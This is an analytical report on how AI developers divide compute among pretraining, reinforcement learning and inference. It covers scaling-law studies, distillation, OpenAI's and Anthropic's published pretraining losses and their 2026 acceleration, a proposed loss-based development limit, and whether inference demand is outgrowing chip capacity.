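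The formula adds the gains from training and inference, which implies that a weak model benefits as much from longer thinking as a strong one. On hard tasks, the evidence suggests that stronger models benefit more. If so, using too little compute for training also reduces the gain from inference, and an unbalanced budget hurts performance more than in the examples above.

### Smaller models trained on more data

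Training and inference compute both grow with the parameter count N, so a developer that expects heavy use has a reason to choose a smaller model. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model. Developers often summarise it as about 20 training tokens per parameter.

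Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. They fixed the pretraining loss a developer wants to reach and looked for the model size and amount of data that minimise:

total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens in use

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* gives the example of a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data can reach the same loss. Training it takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more, but inference takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP less, so total compute falls by 17%. The saving grows with use. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, switching to a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data cuts total compute by 28%.

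The savings in money can be much larger than the savings in FLOP. For a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 2 trillion tokens of inference, switching to the best alternative saves only about 1% of the FLOP, but the Chinchilla model costs 36% more than the cheapest one. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and only 1% when generating text. The figure for generating text is the lowest they cite, so a company that serves many users at once would save less.

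This strategy works only if small models keep learning from very large amounts of data. To test this, the team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although formulas fitted to ordinary runs overestimated how much the extra data would help. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 190 trillion tokens, so the supply of text limits this approach for larger models.

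A developer must also choose a model's size before knowing how much people will use it. If demand is lower than expected, some of the extra training was wasted, and if demand is higher, every answer uses more compute than necessary.

### Why smaller models make RL cheaper

RL also takes more compute as models get larger, because a larger model needs more FLOP both to generate each rollout token and to train on it. For the same compute, a 7-billion-parameter model can produce and learn from 86% more rollout tokens than a 13-billion-parameter model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* likewise reports that, among models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, larger models completed fewer rollouts and updates within a fixed compute budget. The best way to divide that budget also changed with the grader. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training reward was highest when updates took about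 72% of compute under simple automatic rewards, but only about 45% when a second model graded the reasoning steps.

Using a smaller model to reduce the compute per rollout helps only if the model learns about as much from each rollout. In the ScaleRL study, the larger Scout model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of its RL compute, so a smaller model can need more compute to reach the same performance. But the smaller models that Sardana and colleagues recommend have the same pretraining loss as the larger ones they replace, and Shen and colleagues found that this loss largely predicts performance after RL. In the chess experiments, increasing pretraining tokens also steepened the RL curve more than increasing parameters by a similar proportion. Both results favour a small model with long pretraining, provided they hold at larger scales.

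RL alone doesn't seem to justify training on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Shen and colleagues combined their formula for RL with one for pretraining loss, then searched for the best model size, number of pretraining tokens and amount of RL under a fixed compute budget. The best number of pretraining tokens did not differ systematically from the Chinchilla recommendation. Their budget left out the compute used to run the model after release, and reducing that compute is the main reason to train smaller models for longer.

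### Choosing size, data and attempts together

Sardana and colleagues assumed that users need the same number of tokens whatever the size of the model. If a developer can also make several attempts at each question, a smaller model has a second advantage, because it can make more attempts for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts k to the Chinchilla formula for loss:

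loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here E is the loss that more compute cannot remove, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to measured results. A fixed inference budget allows k = budget / 2N attempts, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts.

The team fitted the formula to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and found that the best models were much smaller than Chinchilla models and were trained on far more data. In one test, all models had the same training and inference budgets. The best small model had 37 million parameters, about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and enough compute for 27 attempts. It found the missing last word of a passage at least once in 49.9% of cases. The best Chinchilla model had 455 million parameters and enough compute for only about two attempts, and it succeeded in 27.3% of cases. The small models kept their advantage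 after fine-tuning, but the best number of training tokens per parameter was somewhat lower. This fits earlier findings that models with very long pretraining are harder to fine-tune.

These results probably overstate how small a model should be. A question counts as solved if any attempt is right, so the results leave out the problem of choosing among attempts. Roberts and colleagues tested only models under a billion parameters on simple tasks, and their forecasts extend to training runs about 400,000 times larger than those in the test above. They also fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their formula shows how to use each budget but not how to divide compute between them.

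*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) combines model size, training data and inference tokens in one framework. It includes the extra computation that long answers require, which the 2N rule leaves out. It too finds that inference scaling shifts the best allocation away from the one given by rules that consider only training.

### Turning inference back into training

A developer can have a model reason at length about many problems, discard the answers that fail a check, and train the next model on the rest. If the next model learns to give such answers directly, the developer uses the compute for long reasoning once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question. DeepMind improved AlphaZero in this way, using search to find better moves than the network would have chosen by itself and then training the network to favor those moves.

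The potential savings are large. The model from the start of the report has 100 billion active parameters and took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. If it needs 10,000 tokens per attempt and half its attempts are correct, producing a million correct answers takes 20 billion tokens, or 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than 0.1% of its pretraining compute. If a new model of the same size could then answer similar questions in 500 tokens, it would save that much compute after about 2 million answers.

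In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference that improves answers for users from inference that a company uses inside its training programme. The second kind can use chips that would otherwise be idle. Companies need enough chips to serve users at the busiest times, and Patel and Kourabi report that at least one company uses the spare capacity at other times to generate training data.

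Distillation provides the clearest evidence that models can learn from such data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The version trained on R1's written reasoning scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME competition, while the version trained directly with RL scored 47.0%. Yue and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested, so distillation did more than help the model choose among answers it could already produce.

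Those students learned to write long reasoning, so their answers still took a lot of compute. In *Scale or Reason*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model can learn from long reasoning and still answer briefly. They had one large Qwen3 model answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, then trained smaller models on different mixtures of the two. When they shuffled the two kinds of example together, with reasoning in 25% to 50% of them, the students did substantially better at mathematics than students trained only on direct answers, and their answers stayed short.

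### How far model-written data can go

Vladimir Nesov doubts that this method can work at the scale of pretraining. When OpenAI's o3-mini was new, Nesov pointed out that other developers had roughly matched its benchmark results by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems. That made reasoning training look like a one-time improvement that needed little data. Going much further would require many more problems with checkable answers, which might run out, and training methods that nobody had tried at that scale. Nesov still expected large gains from applying the same reasoning training to larger base models.

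In the earlier example, filling a 10-trillion-token pretraining run with 500-token answers would take 20 billion solved problems. At 20,000 tokens of thinking for each correct answer, generating them would take 13 times as much compute as the pretraining run. Keeping the reasoning in the training text would reduce this to about a billion problems and two thirds of the run's compute. The supply of tasks has grown a lot since Nesov wrote, but at the prices given earlier, even $1 billion of RL compute uses only about 420,000 tasks. For now, checked answers are more realistic as a small, valuable part of the training data than as a replacement for most of it.

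Distillation is also limited because someone must first build the stronger model. *DeepSeek-R1* says that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond the existing level may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs. In experiments by Boizard and colleagues, the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.7% on open-ended mathematics after learning only from examples with reasoning, while its teacher scored 92.1%.

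Very small student models can do worse when they learn from reasoning instead of direct answers. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this change lowered scores on general multiple-choice questions from 49.6% to 43.5%. When the training examples covered only mathematics, it lowered the same model's scores on general open-ended questions by 23.6 points, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's scores by only 1.6. Small models often wrote long passages that made no progress, and across all model sizes, wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones.

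Larger students gained a lot from the reasoning, but they took more compute to train and run. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student that learned to reason scored 55.4%, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter student that answered directly. But reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long as direct ones. At equal compute, a larger model that answered directly was usually as good or better, and reasoning became competitive mainly on open-ended tasks for students with at least 7 billion parameters. For many everyday questions, a developer would therefore do better to train a somewhat larger model than to train a small one to reason at length.

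## Why larger pretraining runs paused and then returned

Under the allocation rules in the previous section, a developer with a growing budget should enlarge pretraining along with RL and inference. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5, then went back to a smaller training run for GPT-5. Its base models began to improve again in 2026, much faster than before. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their models' pretraining losses, which help show how much of the progress in those years came from pretraining.

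### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, public benchmarks had become unreliable because their questions often appeared in training data, so OpenAI judged the model more by its loss on internal code kept out of that data. By that measure, the larger run worked. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later.

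GPT-4.5 did less well as a product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at its launch that it would not lead the benchmarks, and it scored below o1 on the ECI. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The company stopped offering the model to developers in July 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, whereas GPT-4 had taken about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 still used GPT-4o as its base model, OpenAI did not need a new pretraining run for it.

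### Reasons for the pause

Larger pretraining runs paused partly because RL offered more improvement for the same compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, RL takes 5, and the developer has another 45 available. Using the 45 units for RL would increase RL compute tenfold, which by Ord's estimates would add about 15 points on a mathematics test like AIME. Using them for pretraining would increase pretraining compute by only 45%, which would add about 7 points.

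The advantage disappears as RL grows. If RL already takes 100 units, the extra 45 add only about 2 points in RL but still add 7 in pretraining. On these estimates, the next unit of compute adds more in pretraining than in RL once RL uses about a third as much compute as pretraining. A developer that started with very little RL would therefore stop enlarging pretraining for a while and later return to it, even if nothing went wrong. Ord's estimates are rough, so the crossover could be quite different.

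Serving costs also favoured smaller models. At GPT-4.5's price, an answer with a 10,000-token chain of thought would have cost $1.50, compared with 10 cents at GPT-4o's price. RL rollouts would also have cost more. OpenAI seems to have used its better pretraining methods partly to make models cheaper. GPT-4 cost developers $30 per million input tokens at its launch in 2023. GPT-4o had a similar loss but cost $2.50 by late 2024, so a flat loss doesn't mean that pretraining research had stalled.

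A shortage of text could have had the same effect, as in Hao and Merrill's model of a profit-maximising developer. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, so the supply of data can't have been a hard limit. Developers may have worked around the shortage with better data or text written by models.

OpenAI may also have tried to train larger models and failed. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, calls it basically common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI did complete a large run in that period, GPT-4.5, so any failures must have involved going further or making such a model practical to use. The pause is evidence that RL was a good substitute for more pretraining if OpenAI chose RL because it was better value, but if its larger runs failed, the company would have turned to RL even if the returns were worse.

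### What OpenAI measured

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post argues that pretraining is the source of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mostly harness it. It reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

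log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

Log-perplexity is easier to interpret as the typical probability the model gives each token, e^(−log-perplexity), or as the number of bits needed to store each token if the model is used to compress the text. The table converts the losses given in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), an account of the figures by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

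| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% | 1.32 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | 0.732 | 48% | 1.06 |

These small differences add up over a long passage. GPT-6.2 Astra assigns a typical 100-token piece of this code about 4 million times the probability that GPT-4 did.

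According to 自由時報, OpenAI saw important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began making breakthroughs on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability reaches about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. The thresholds come from looking back at models OpenAI had already built. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

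The measure leaves out most of the effect of RL and longer thinking on a model. OpenAI measures the base model before RL, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a chain of thought does not lower the loss. The figures therefore help separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of the other two uses of compute.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

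*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals more than two and a half years of progress at that rate. RL accounts for much of the gain, although o3 also used far more compute on each answer.

The same pattern held over a longer period. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. This strengthens nostalgebraist's argument that large-scale RL caused OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because a better base model can't have been the cause if the base model barely changed.

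The mathematical breakthroughs suggest that RL and inference compute can't fully replace larger pretraining runs. OpenAI increased RL and thinking time throughout 2025, but by Pachocki's account the major results came only after pretraining loss had fallen well below GPT-4's. If RL could fully replace pretraining, a model with a loss of 0.9 and enough RL should have been able to produce them.

Neither fact settles the matter. The models that made the breakthroughs also had newer RL training and larger inference budgets than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that changes only the base model. The GPT-4o comparison is better evidence because it keeps the base model's loss nearly constant, but it uses benchmarks that o3 could do well on without a better base model. The two facts are compatible if RL adds a lot at any level of pretraining but some problems still can't be solved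 below a certain level.

### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted the losses of 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one, with two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting date for the break was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

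The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR now gives a range of roughly 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work. There is also less than a year of data after the break.

The loss fell unevenly before the break. At the earlier trend line's rate of 0.022 a year, it would have fallen by 0.07 to 0.09 between GPT-3.5's release in 2022 and the break. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by 0.073. Most of the slow decline in the first period therefore came from that step, and the loss then changed little for a long time, except with GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3.

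If the newer rate continued, OpenAI's released models would reach a loss of 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra. At the older rate, they would take almost three years. So few models are a weak basis for either forecast, especially if part of the recent improvement came from a backlog that OpenAI can use only once.

### Why capability scores did not speed up too

If a base model's loss reflects its intelligence, capability scores should also have started rising faster in February 2026. METR found no such break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from a December 5 note by three METR researchers, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better token use in different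 proportions over time.

On this account, RL and longer thinking drove most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, and better base models accounted for a larger share in 2026. Overall progress could then continue at a similar rate even though its sources changed. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in an unfinished note that has had less review than its research reports.

If it is right, it suggests that RL and longer thinking added less in 2026 than before. If they had added as much, a much better base model should have made scores rise faster. That would fit You's forecast that RL's rapid growth would end around 2026. But the lower loss might add little to the scores if the ECI's benchmarks have few problems that need a better base model, or if the loss fell partly for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

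### Possible causes of the faster fall

The simplest explanation for the faster fall is that OpenAI was catching up. In a thread about METR's analysis, gw points to Spud, a new OpenAI base model from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then quickly enlarged its runs because it had more chips by then. Five or six months passed between Spud and the base model that gw thinks GPT-6.2 Astra uses. That was enough time for another run, since the largest ones take three to four months according to outside estimates.

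A delay can produce a sharp break even if research progresses steadily. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.152 in about 3.7 years, or 0.041 a year. If OpenAI had released the same improvement gradually, the loss would never have fallen as fast as 0.156 a year. gw doesn't claim that this account is certain but regards it as the default unless another explanation proves better, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

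自由時報 reports a similar account from Pachocki, who credits the 2026 gains mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. Pachocki expects this to change and thinks AI could help bring a series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

The timing also makes AI-assisted research an unlikely cause of the initial break. If a run takes three to four months, a model released in February or March 2026 must have started training by late 2025, and OpenAI must have done most of the research before that. AI agents were much weaker then. They could have contributed more to the models released later in 2026, but agents that made all research faster should have improved RL as well as pretraining, and OpenAI's capability scores show no second speed-up.

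At Anthropic, by contrast, METR found a recent speed-up in capability scores and attributed most of it to AI doing AI research. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell how much of the speed-up involved pretraining. The two companies may have sped up for different reasons.

### Whether the measurement is at fault

The choice of data could explain part of the curve. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and developers have been training models on more code. That training could lower the loss without improving a model much at anything else, which would explain why capability scores did not start rising faster. Toby Ord raised this objection, and he also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI says the held-out dataset is small.

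The best available check comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, calculated their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only data from after the models' training cutoffs. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the three losses correlated strongly and that the choice among them had little effect on how well loss predicted capability. But the correlations were weaker for some individual datasets, and OpenAI's figures come from only one dataset.

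OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the flat stretch of the chart. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that compresses the code equally well needs about 5% more bits per token, so GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would become about 0.96. Without a correction, the chart wouldn't show a real improvement of that size. Pretraining may therefore have improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the chart suggests. The change can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again, and it shouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 if o3 was built on GPT-4o.

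### Compute and better methods

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can only estimate how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law gives a rough idea of the size of the task. With an exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.913 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 by compute alone requires:

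(0.913 / 0.761)^(1 / 0.050) ≈ 38 times the compute

The law comes from much smaller models and different text. It also includes no minimum loss, even though part of any text is unpredictable, so the real requirement is probably higher.

OpenAI had resources on this scale. Its computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which allows a run 16 times as large if pretraining keeps the same share of the total. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, they would add a factor of nine over two years, making the combined gain equivalent to 144 times the original compute, well above 38. On a logarithmic scale, chips contribute 56% of that increase and algorithms 44%. The actual split could be very different, because OpenAI has not disclosed how large its 2026 runs were, but two years of ordinary progress could account for the fall.

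Better methods probably mattered more at Anthropic. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for all training, which is less than 3.7 times the 2.7 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. By the same scaling law, a 3.7-fold increase would lower the loss by only about 6%, so any larger improvement in these models must have come from better data or methods. The Mythos and Fable models may have used more compute, and they could include the company's largest improvements.

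### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026, by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses. METR added them to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

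OpenAI had both the longer pause and the sharper break, which supports the idea that it was catching up. But a delay at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, if it did. More chips, better methods and AI-assisted research could each have helped both companies. Anthropic's curve also makes it less likely that OpenAI's result is only a product of its own code.

Kaplan instead concludes that a company that tracked only its loss would miss much of what makes its models capable, because large-scale RL produced large gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss. The same pattern appears at a second company, where the three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but rising scores. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

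### A limit on pretraining loss

The two chief scientists published these figures in a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and that each company cross a limit only after it reaches an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal doesn't yet include specific limits. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of new abilities, not a safety threshold.

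Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss also covers progress from better methods, which is why a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers it. But it doesn't cover RL or inference. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: a limit would encourage companies to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's recent history suggests that the second concern is realistic. Its loss changed little for almost three years, then fell rapidly once the company used the research and chips it had accumulated.

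The concern about RL assumes that RL can at least partly substitute for pretraining. Even a poor substitute is enough, because if companies can't improve their base models further, RL becomes the best available use of their compute even if its returns are poor.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain under such a limit. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a linear formula:

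ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (the value of c, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for leading companies, a limit on how low loss could go would cut the pace of progress by about half.

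Ord's estimates lead to a similar figure. Using the weights in the previous section, pretraining accounts for half of the improvement when pretraining, RL and inference compute all grow at the same rate, so half would remain if pretraining compute stopped growing. The two figures probably agree by coincidence, because Ivanov's includes gains from better methods as well as more compute.

Both figures could be too high or too low. Under a limit, companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to RL, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than in Ivanov's data. But some open-weight models learned from the answers of stronger closed models, and that source of progress would weaken if the closed models' base models stopped improving. Ivanov's formula also adds the effects of loss and time separately, so it assumes that a year of RL progress helps a weak base model as much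 as a strong one. Shen and colleagues' experiments contradict that assumption.

Companies might also evade the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable. More plausible tricks would be harder to detect. Even without such tricks, differences in tokenizers and training data make it hard to apply one limit to several companies.

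### What RL did for pretraining

OpenAI's figures are evidence against the idea that RL permanently replaced larger pretraining runs. The company had the most experience with large-scale RL, but it returned to improving its base models. It would have had little reason to do so if more RL could have produced the same gains for less.

The figures fit better with RL filling a gap. For about two years, RL and longer thinking kept OpenAI's models improving while pretraining stayed at nearly the same level. This was substitution in the growth sense, and it produced a large gain of 22 ECI points between GPT-4o and o3. But it happened when RL compute was small enough to increase tenfold at little cost, which is no longer true at companies where RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

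RL may also have made better base models more useful. GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product partly because it had a strong base model but no reasoning training, and later models could use similar pretraining gains much more effectively. But the ECI gives only weak support for this. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 and scored at most 162.5, the record in mid-August 2026. It therefore gained at most 25 points over GPT-4.5, hardly more than the 22 points o3 gained over GPT-4o, which was a weaker starting point. If RL helped better base models much more on these benchmarks, GPT-5.5's gain should have been larger, especially since OpenAI had another year to improve its RL.

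The evidence that pretraining complements RL and inference compute is stronger in small controlled experiments and in the mathematical results that appeared at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-4o's base model the same RL training and inference budget as GPT-6.2 Astra and comparing the two on the same open problems. Until a company publishes such a comparison, the best evidence from the largest models is that RL could sustain progress for about two years without a much better base model, and that OpenAI then chose to build one.

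## How inference demand competes with training for chips and power

OpenAI returned to improving its base models while its customers were using far more compute than before. A chip serving customers can't train a model at the same time, so growing demand for inference can hold back both pretraining and RL. But revenue from customers also pays for more chips.

### How developers divide their compute

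The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI broke down the company's cloud spending for that year, using press reports and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, of which about $500 million, or a tenth, went to final training runs. According to Denain and Wu, the rest of such a budget pays for smaller test runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Final runs probably accounted for more than a tenth of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

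Serving customers seems to have taken a larger share since then. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and puts the projected R&D part at about $9 billion, or 56%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If $19 billion of that goes to R&D, as OpenAI expected, the R&D share falls to 38%. These figures come from different reports and may not count the same things, so the real drop could be smaller. On these figures, R&D compute spending would still roughly double, even as its share fell by about a third.

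Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's, or roughly $6.5 billion, so training and research would account for just over 60% of it. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, mentions a similar R&D share in the Scientific American interview *What is the AI compute crunch*.

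These shares leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that including them would add about 25% to each company's total. All of that is inference, so an R&D share of 60% would become 48%. The omission matters especially for Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in over two fifths of its revenue by offering Claude on their own cloud platforms (Strauss and O'Reilly, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, 2026).

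Google's figures are harder to interpret because they divide compute by business and don't separate training from serving. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which includes outside customers' work and inference for businesses using its Gemini models. The other half goes to Google DeepMind and internal systems such as recommendations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Its estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic.

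Research also uses more and more inference. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the tokens that OpenAI's researchers use in coding agents at the prices customers pay. A year of monthly doubling would multiply this use about 4,000 times, so the pace can't last long. But this use means that some of the compute in the R&D half runs inference, like the compute that serves customers.

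### How many tokens the world's chips can write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text AI chips could produce if they did nothing but serve users. It assumes that every user gets Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active. It also assumes that the model runs on the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, linked in racks of 72. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

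A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. A GB200 rack reads the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory in about 0.9 milliseconds and uses them for every token in the batch. The arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond. With 100 such prompts, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds but reading the parameters still takes only about 1 millisecond, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

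In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Memory speed limits this stage because the rack must reread the parameters for each token. Those reads take 868 milliseconds for a 1,000-token answer, however many requests share them. The rack must also reread its stored record of each request's earlier text, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request.

A rack can overlap the two stages by working on new prompts while it waits for memory. The time for a batch of B requests is then the longer of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time:

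time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

| Requests in the batch | Arithmetic time | Memory time | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 |

Each request added to a batch, up to about 870, lowers the cost per token because more requests share each read of the model's parameters. Beyond that, adding requests makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost further.

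Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The corrected estimate for one GB200 rack is about 400,000 output tokens per second. For all the racks together, the result depends heavily on prompt length. The last column includes the prompt tokens that the chips also process.

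| Prompt and answer length | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, but total tokens fall less than threefold. Most of the drop therefore comes from processing much more input for each token written. The last row is meant to represent long agent sessions, but it may understate their output because Epoch AI treated each request as new. An agent's requests mostly repeat text that the chips have already processed.

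### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year, the rate at which the chips' total arithmetic speed grows. Their total memory speed grows faster, at 4.1 times a year, so arithmetic speed sets the limit in the long run.

Demand is harder to measure than supply. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, a figure that probably includes prompts. The research firm Exponential View estimates the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second. Both figures have been growing about tenfold a year. If supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year, so even a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in about two years.

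But the surplus looks larger than that. If the 5 billion tokens include prompts, they amount to only 3% to 8% of the totals in the table, and demand would take another two to three years to catch up. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks a shortage is near or has already begun, partly because of how much AI programmers might use. It estimates that about 14 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it as intensively as Meta's employees or some of Apple's engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could produce with the longest prompts.

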